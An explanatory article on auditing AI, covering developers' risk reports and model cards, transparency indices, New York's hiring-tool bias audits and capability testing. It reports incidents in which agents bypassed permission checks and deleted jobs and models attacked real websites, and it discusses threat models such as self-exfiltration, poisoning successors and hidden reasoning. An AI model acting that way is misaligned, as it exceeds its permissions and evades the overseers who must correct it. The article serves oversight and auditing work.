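A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it meets either of two conditions. The first is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, to two years of progress in one, that plausibly comes largely from automation. If a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold one (9 × 9), because the second year's gain multiplies the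 first. Anthropic was less confident about this rating than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models.

The argument about misalignment is the most formal part of the report. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could do catastrophic damage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control. It then divides the risk into three kinds: misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind,

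risk = probability × expected harm if it happens × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

If the probability were 10%, the harm 1,000 units and the unprevented share 20%, the risk would be 20 units (these numbers are also invented). Anthropic mostly uses words instead of numbers. For example, it considers the expected harm from known misalignment low and thinks its safeguards would probably limit that harm. It considers severe, widespread, undetected misalignment very unlikely, but is less sure it could limit the harm if such misalignment existed.

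Much of this depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to reliably plan or act against Anthropic without leaving signs of it. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. An auditor with limited time could sensibly check that claim first.

The rest of the report covers issues that cut across the threats, including several incidents. In one, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent a broad task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks it meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company had no monitoring record to check. In other incidents, training exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which could teach them to hide their thinking.

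The report also gives monitoring rates for different kinds of internal traffic. One monitor examines 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but 0.2% of some other traffic in which models use tools. An appendix lists ten controls that protect model weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them, and the public version doesn't show which six.

Anthropic's policy is to share the unredacted version of each report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. The policy requires a full outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions prevent readers from judging whether they agree with the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for this report.

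## What developers' own risk documents leave out

Few developers write as much about risk as Anthropic does. The model cards that companies and individual programmers post on Hugging Face are at the other end of the range. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) downloaded all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects.

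Rao and colleagues found such a section in 64,116 cards, or 14%. Of these, 54,448 (about 85%) contained no substantive information about risk. In 52,983 cards the developer had left the default template unchanged, and many of the rest only referred readers to another card. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of all those on the site, had real content, but removing duplicates reduced them to 2,672.

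They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pull out the individual risks and sort them into categories. Its answers agreed with human ones 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards and 84% of the time when it categorised a sample of 50 risks. After more checking by hand, they had a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks.

In this count, an empty card for a student's experiment carries the same weight as one for a model with a million users. The count is therefore good evidence of how most people fill in the form but weak evidence about the largest developers.

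### More cards, mostly empty

In 2024, Liang and colleagues published a study of 32,111 Hugging Face model cards collected in October 2022. According to *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), developers tended to fill in training details and neglect environmental impact and evaluation. Readers could therefore learn how a model was built more easily than how well it worked.

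Rao and colleagues reused the 2022 cards to look for changes, and report that the share with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%. This fall is doubtful because they give the number of 2022 cards with such a section as 5,546 in one place and 4,546 in another. If the lower number is correct, the 2022 share was also 14%.

The change in what the sections contained is much clearer. In 2022, 4,179 of them had some information about risk, which is at least 75% on either count. In 2024, only 15% did. The number of cards with real risk content slightly more than doubled over those two years, while the total number of cards grew 14-fold. Rao and colleagues suspect that people who adapt an existing model often reuse its risk section, which would explain the copies but not the blank templates.

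### The harms that developers did not list

Rao and colleagues also compared developers' lists with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Kind of harm | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system itself | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
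| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Harm to society, the economy or the environment | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest shortfall is in coverage of malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The developer of one text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces" but didn't say who might use the faces or against whom, so the entry is of little use to a tester or buyer.

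Both columns are biased. The developers' shares include copied text, so a list that a thousand people copied counts a thousand times. The database relies on news reports, which rarely cover slow harms such as declining job quality. But copying does not explain why developers list malicious use so rarely, because malicious use also makes up only 4% of the catalogue's distinct risks.

Academic researchers gave more attention to malicious use, which made up 17% of the risks in a large collection of their work, but less to misinformation, at 6%. Developers know how their model fails on long texts or rare dialects but are less likely to know how a fraudster would use it, so an auditor shouldn't treat the risks listed in a model card as the only ones to test.

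### What the larger companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The final average was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

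The fall partly reflects a harder test, so the answers for 2025 are more informative than the trend. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the questions, made several others stricter and left only nine unchanged. Also, only seven companies filled in their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, so the researchers had to search public documents for the other six.

| What the company made public | Companies out of 13 |
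|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it added after the main training | 8 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning its safeguard tests | 0 |
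| How much the training data overlaps with the capability tests | 0 |

Companies were far more willing to name risks and safeguards than to publish evidence about them. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards work.

IBM had the highest score, 95. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so IBM would have scored just as high if the results it published were terrible. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, they shared nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. The index covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect.

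Developers publish even less documentation for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, using material available by the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (eight per agent). Only four agents had a safety evaluation of the agent itself.

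Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which have their own risk documents. Staufer and colleagues sensibly left these out and counted only information about the agents. But they did not test the agents, and "none found" in their entries means only that they found no information, so some developers may have done careful work that they never published. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

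The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the latest broad comparison of leading companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence for 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework. xAI had published one, but its dangerous-capability tests included no data on automated AI research. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

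These grades are less exact than they look. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the indicators include matters other than disclosure, such as military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so their low grades may be partly due to not responding. The experts also relied heavily on what companies had published about themselves. They could mark a company down for a missing test, but they could not rerun the tests it reported.

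### Why the documents are incomplete

Copying is the simplest cause. Someone who adapts a model may remove a safeguard or train it for a new use, then publish it with the original model's list of risks. Even the sections with real content often included sentences that would apply to almost any model. Rao and colleagues quote one developer's warning that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models".

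Larger companies write their own text and choose their own criteria. The security blog ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has no chapter on hacking, even though hacking incidents were the main reason the misalignment rating rose. A reader who looked only at the report's four threat models could miss these incidents.

Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz accepts AI substituting for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

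Two companies may test for the same thing and still publish results that can't be compared. Suppose one developer reports that 2% of jailbreaks worked on its model and another reports 6%. The first may have tried 50 old prompts that its filters already recognised, while the second paid experts to attack its model for a month. Unless the reports include the prompts and describe the effort, readers can't tell from these rates which model is safer.

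Free Systems' website *Model Cards* puts 28 models from nine developers side by side, which makes it easier to spot a subject that one company skipped. However, it can't convert results from one company's test into results on another's. Comparing the documents by hand is also hard because of their length. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, is about 28,000 words.

Developers publish some risk documents too late to help, and others never. Wan and colleagues found that nine of the 13 companies had not published risk test results when they released their main model, which is when customers decide whether to use it. Companies may also test and publicize a model less if they keep it for themselves. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on its internal Model 2.

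A document can also be accurate sentence by sentence and still give too favourable an impression. In an unusual check for this, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review a draft of the August report for omissions, misstatements and excessive redaction. In its review, which took 24 minutes, the model described the draft as largely faithful but one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment.

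Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not change the section or the redaction. A Claude model reviewing a report on Claude models has a conflict of interest, so its praise is weak evidence. Its criticisms are more credible because Anthropic had access to the same records and did not dispute them.

### A gap that nobody at Anthropic had noticed

Honest and careful authors can still leave out a problem they don't know about. The clearest example is the gap of about eleven months in Anthropic's biological classifiers, during which contractors exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with its models. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open, and later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The authors had described the classifiers without checking whether they were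 working on those platforms.

Because the log was also off, an employee who looked for alerts from contractors would have found none, just as if the classifiers had been running and nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

Outside vendors had screened the contractors, and according to The Next Web, many of these vendors could not have kept out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic worries about. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

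Anthropic later searched for misuse by having another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

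Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated exchanges. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how many dangerous messages Sonnet 5 missed, and someone avoiding attention could have split a project into harmless-looking questions.

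Anthropic then corrected its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That warning also applies to the other safeguards in the same report, and to other companies, which may have similar settings and may not have looked for them.

Two fairly simple tests might have revealed the gap in February, although careful reading would not have. For each route by which people reach the models, an auditor could have sent a request that the classifiers should block. The auditor could also have compared the traffic on each route with the number of requests recorded as checked by the classifiers, and asked why one busy route had no record. Both tests need a complete list of routes. The company's list might have left out the contractors' platforms, as its risk report did, so the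 auditor would have had to check it against billing or computing records.

Anthropic discovered a similar problem in July 2026, when it found that its models had attacked real websites during tests in which they had unintended internet access. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz cites these incidents to question Anthropic's confidence that it would notice if a model were badly misaligned.

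### The case for self-reports

Anthropic might have taken longer to find its own incidents if OpenAI had said nothing. When one developer admits a failure, others can learn where to look, which is one of the reasons Anthropic gives for publishing its failures. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

Developers also know things that outsiders can't easily discover. Only Anthropic had the contractors' transcripts and the code that turned the classifiers off. An outside tester who sent dangerous requests to the public version of Claude would have found the classifiers working, and could have tested for months without learning that Claude could also be reached without them.

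Some of what developers publish goes against their own interests, which makes it more believable. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind after reading the August one, which contained alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but was surprised that Anthropic described them. His praise assumes that the company did not leave out the worst. An article on ai.rud.is calls the ratings the least interesting part of the report and the descriptions of incidents the most useful, because they are specific enough to disprove.

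In a developer's risk report, an account of a fault that gives dates, numbers and a cause usually deserves more trust than a general statement that risk is low. It doesn't prove that the company has disclosed everything, because a company may describe a fault it has fixed and omit one it hasn't. Readers can also discourage candour by treating the company with the most published failures as the least safe, since a developer with the same gap and no risk report would have avoided the bad headlines in August.

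Outside reviewers also need written claims to check. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk from the company's models was very low, and Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR, so readers could compare the three. Anthropic's later reports gave METR specific claims to dispute, including a miscounted survey in February and an understated acceleration of research in August. METR could not have explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* why the survey was weak evidence if Anthropic had not relied on it in writing.

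Regular requests for the same information can improve what companies disclose. At the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made voluntary security commitments to the US government had published nothing about how they protected their models' weights. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies had described their protections. These counts cover different groups of companies, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies disclosed new information because it was requested for the index.

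### Signs of a weak document

A reader without inside access can still look for warning signs:

- The list of risks would fit any model, or matches another model's card word for word.
- The developer names a safeguard but gives no results for it, or doesn't state which users and routes it covers.
- A percentage appears without the number of attempts, the version tested or the effort that testers made.
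- A threshold has new wording, and the developer doesn't say whether the model would have crossed the old one.
- The tests used an earlier version of the model, or the results came out after customers had started using it.
- The developer reports "no evidence of misuse" without explaining how it searched and whether the logs were on.
- A long report on a widely used system contains no incidents, failed tests or corrections to earlier reports.

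## Measuring unequal outcomes in automated decisions

An auditor can measure what a system does instead of relying on the developer's account. This is easiest for programs that sort people, because every decision leaves a record that someone can count. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require such counts for commercial software, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). Under the city's Local Law 144, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results.

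### An audit under Local Law 144

If the retailer with the CV-screening program is hiring for a shop in New York, it first has to work out whether the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the retailer's recruiters give the program's score the same weight as an interview, the retailer needs no audit, even though a competitor with the same program may need one.

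If the law applies, the retailer hires an auditor. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the program. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the retailer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of the program's real decisions. Several employers can pool their records, and the retailer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the program. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data but must explain where the test data came from.

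The auditor then sorts applicants by sex, by seven categories of race and ethnicity, and by the 14 combinations of the two. The law doesn't cover age or disability. For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio.

In a new hypothetical example, the program forwarded 90 of 300 men (30%) and 48 of 200 women (24%). The impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.80.

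When a program scores applicants instead of choosing among them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the shares is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

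Before using the program, the retailer has to post a summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. The retailer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the program at least ten business days in advance and explain how to request another selection process, though it doesn't have to offer one.

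The law doesn't set a minimum ratio either, so the retailer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the program without violating Local Law 144. The fines are for skipping the audit, the publication or the notices. They are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### What a ratio of 0.80 can show

The women's ratio only just meets the four-fifths rule of thumb. If the program had forwarded one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, so an auditor should ask how much of the gap could be due to chance.

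A standard way to do this is to calculate a 95% confidence interval. If the program forwarded *a* of *m* women and *b* of *n* men, the interval is

ratio × e^(±1.96 × s), where s = √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n).

Here s = √(1/48 − 1/200 + 1/90 − 1/300), or about 0.154. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.301, so the interval runs from 0.80 × e^(−0.301) to 0.80 × e^(0.301), or about 0.59 to 1.08.

The auditor can report that, among these 500 applicants, the program forwarded women at 80% of the rate for men. But the auditor can't conclude that the program meets the four-fifths rule in general, or that it disadvantages women, because the data are consistent with long-run ratios from well below 0.80 to slightly above 1. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would be 0.73 to 0.88. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation for the gap, although the long-run ratio could still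 be above or below 0.80. Even then, the ratio wouldn't establish the cause. The men might have had more shop experience, or the program might have marked women down.

The rules don't require employers to publish a margin of error, but readers can calculate one from the number of applicants, which employers must publish. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. The margin of error runs from about 0.44 to 1.40, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that, like this one, makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

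Applicants who don't state their sex or race add another kind of uncertainty. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far they could change a group's selection rate by assuming that all of them belong to that group:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown).

If another 40 people had applied to the retailer without stating their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 48 ÷ 240 (20%) to 88 ÷ 240 (37%). Dividing by the men's 30% gives a ratio between 0.67 and 1.22. This range assumes that all 40 were women and that either none or all of them were selected. That is extreme, but it shows how little an auditor may know when many people leave the question blank.

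The four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, has also been losing federal support. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still be liable for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, has asked the White House to review its proposal to withdraw the guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

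New York's formula doesn't depend on the guidelines, but its list of groups comes from a yearly federal report on companies' workforces. In July the administration moved to end that report, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The EEOC voted in December to drop it, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). The city may now have to write its own list.

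### Why definitions of fairness conflict

The impact ratio measures equal selection, which means choosing the same share of each group. Fairness has other reasonable definitions. Under equal error rates, a program rejects the same share of each group's suitable applicants and forwards the same share of each group's unsuitable ones. Under calibration, a score means the same thing for everyone, so if 80% of men with a high score would do the job well, 80% of women with a high score would too.

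In the invented example below, the program forwards everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would do the job well | 50 | 35 |
| High scores (forwarded) | 50, of whom 40 are suitable | 25, of whom 20 are suitable |
| Low scores (rejected) | 50, of whom 10 are suitable | 75, of whom 15 are suitable |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
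| Suitable applicants rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Unsuitable applicants forwarded | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

The scores are calibrated, because in both groups 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are suitable. But the impact ratio is 0.50, and a suitable person in group B is twice as likely to be rejected as one in group A.

The employer could make selection equal by also forwarding 25 of group B's low scorers, chosen at random. About five of them would be suitable. Half of the people forwarded from group B would then do the job well, compared with 80% from group A. The program would forward 38% of group B's unsuitable applicants, compared with 20% of group A's.

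A different program could have error rates of 20% in both groups. It would forward 41 people from group B, but only 28 of them (68%) would be suitable, so a recommended person from group B would still be less likely to be suitable than one from group A. Even a program that made no mistakes would forward 50 people from group A and 35 from group B, a ratio of 0.70.

If one group has a larger share of suitable people, a program that makes mistakes can't have both calibrated scores and equal error rates, and better engineering can't remove this conflict. When ProPublica audited the reoffending score, the vendor replied that a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants. That could be true even though the errors fell more heavily on Black defendants.

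An auditor needs to choose the measure before seeing the results, or the vendor can pick whichever one makes its system look best. Error rates are especially hard to check for hiring tools, because employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done.

### Choosing what to predict

Error rates and calibration also depend on what the program is supposed to predict. A 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a substitute for their medical need. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Choosing patients by a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those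 selected from 17.7% to 46.5% (recounted in Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*).

Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One received $10,000 of treatment last year, while the other struggled to get appointments and received $6,000. A program that predicts costs accurately will give the second person a lower score, and an auditor who compares its predictions with the bills will find nothing wrong.

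Hiring tools can have the same problem. A vendor might train a program to predict which applicants managers will rate highly, and managers may rate some groups unfairly. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the test for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). An impact ratio doesn't show whether a program meets that test. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.00 with enough applicants, even though it measured nothing about their ability to do the job. An auditor should ask the vendor what outcome the program was trained to predict, and compare that outcome with the duties of the job.

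### Auditing without the company's help

An outsider can test for some kinds of discrimination without the company's records. In the best-known paired-application study, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with white-sounding names got callbacks about 9.7% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names about 6.5%, an impact ratio of 0.67. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in experience couldn't explain the gap.

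The method works on software too. Suppose the retailer's program is given 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in having a man's or a woman's first name. It forwards both CVs in 100 pairs, neither in 350, only the man's in 35 and only the woman's in 15. If the program favoured neither sex, the 50 pairs in which it forwarded only one CV should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The selection rates are 27% for men and 23% for women, a ratio of 0.85, so the program would meet the four-fifths rule even though it marks women down for their names.

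Auditors also use scraping, in which software visits web pages and copies what they show. In 2018 Chen and colleagues published a study of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, where recruiters search for CVs. They scraped search results for 35 job titles in 20 US cities, which gave them data on about 855,000 candidates. Women ranked slightly lower than men whose visible details were similar. Controlled experiments showed that the sites did not use a candidate's apparent gender directly, but the researchers couldn't see how the ranking worked.

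*Gender Shades*, the 2018 study of face analysis by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known outside audit of commercial AI. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and used them to test programs that guess a person's gender, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A single error rate for all the faces would have hidden most of this difference.

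In a 2019 follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of all three programs. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between about 1.5% and 17%. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group. The difference suggests that public criticism prompted the three companies to improve their programs, although some might have done so anyway. The companies also knew which test they had done poorly on, so the results on those photographs may overstate the improvement on other faces.

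Amazon disputed the follow-up's methods, a common risk for outside auditors. Birhane and colleagues point out that these auditors usually lack legal protection and can face retaliation from companies. Sites can also block scrapers or change their pages halfway through a study.

### Whether Local Law 144 worked

Researchers had to check compliance with Local Law 144 from the outside too, because the city keeps no public collection of the audits. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

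The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. They may not have used automated tools, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and outsiders had no way to tell. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

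Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, which looked suspiciously few. Auditors told a related research project that many tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

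Interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the American institute Data & Society help explain why some employers publish nothing. "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight," someone with experience at a vendor told the researchers, because it could invite a lawsuit (Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*). An employer with a bad ratio can avoid giving plaintiffs evidence by not publishing it, at the risk of a modest fine. Some clients preferred to wait and see whether the city would enforce the law.

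Auditors also struggled to get data. Many employers didn't record applicants' race or sex, and some argued that they therefore couldn't be biased. Some auditors guessed these from applicants' names, which the law doesn't allow. One company assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. An impact ratio calculated from such a guess is a poor measure of how the actual applicants fared.

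The interviewees did credit the law with giving auditors a standard test and leading some companies to adopt better data practices. One suggested that it was a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better.

By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This conflicts less with the earlier count than it seems to, because a full audit contains 23 ratios, and a small group's ratio can easily fall below 0.80 by chance. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

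In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Using the method described above, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.80. The figure was 28% if applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others. At least one audit used test data with scores from a random-number generator, so its ratios did not measure how the tool treated real applicants.

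The city did little to find such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached it. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't followed its own review procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

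The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more money and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspections should produce more audits, but they won't close the loophole in the definition or stop an employer from using a tool with a low ratio. Some newer audit laws do hold the company accountable for what the auditor finds.

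### Who decides what the system is for

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that even a careful fairness audit can come too late, after an institution has decided what the system should do. An accurate program that treats every group alike can still serve a punitive welfare policy or a hiring process that excludes people. They want auditors to also examine power by asking who defined the problem, who controls the data and the model, who benefits, who is harmed by errors, and who can contest a decision.

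Suppose the retailer's program saves its recruiters 2,000 hours a year, while rejected applicants get no explanation and have nobody to complain to. A ratio of 1.00 wouldn't reflect any of this. LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* similarly distinguishes early work on improving such systems from later work on whether anyone should use them and who should govern them.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an institution makes a policy choice when it sets a system's objective, and that treating the objective as a technical detail protects it from scrutiny. They think auditors should make that choice visible and identify who is responsible for it, but shouldn't take over policy decisions from legislators, regulators and courts.

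This answer works well for questions with a checkable criterion. An auditor can find out who approved the use of cost as a measure of need, or send the retailer a test complaint and see whether a person replies. It is harder to audit whether the retailer should screen applicants by computer at all, because there is no rule or threshold to check it against. The auditor can still record who made that decision, what alternatives they considered and whether applicants had any say.

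## Measuring what general-purpose models can and will do

A hiring tool makes one kind of decision, which an auditor can count. A general-purpose model writes code, answers medical questions and operates other software, so the auditor first has to decide what to measure. The auditor can measure capability (what the model can do at its best), behaviour (what it tends to do when it has a choice) and safeguard strength (how well filters, refusals and monitoring stop people from getting harmful help).

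A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might be able to write working attack code but almost never do so unasked, and its filter might be one that a determined novice could get past. Each of these needs its own test and its own kind of elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out what they are looking for.

| | Capability | Behaviour | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
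| Test design | Tasks with checkable answers | Realistic situations with an opportunity to misbehave | Attacks on the product that customers use |
| Elicitation | Good prompts, tools, time and extra training, with safeguards off | Many varied situations that don't look like tests | Skilled attackers with enough time and a reason to succeed |
| Scoring | Share of tasks solved | Share of runs with a clear violation | Share of attacks that get usable help, or the effort needed to get it |
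| Threshold | The level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards | The highest acceptable rate, given how often the situation arises | The effort that would deter realistic attackers |
| What one positive result proves | The model has the ability | The rate isn't zero | There is a way through, which others can copy |

### Consistency and effort in capability tests

Many capability tests give a model one try at each task and report the share it gets right. This can hide how often the model fails at tasks it is able to do. To measure how often this happens, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools.

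The five most consistent models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but their chance of getting all 16 tries right, four at each of the four variants, averaged only 86%.

If a model got *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four answers from *c*. With five right answers, this is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, even though the single-try score is 83%. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the score for the group, so one wrong answer in 24 reduces it from 100% to 33%.

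If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The top models did better than this because their errors clustered. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. An auditor therefore can't calculate a model's consistency from its single-try score and has to repeat the questions.

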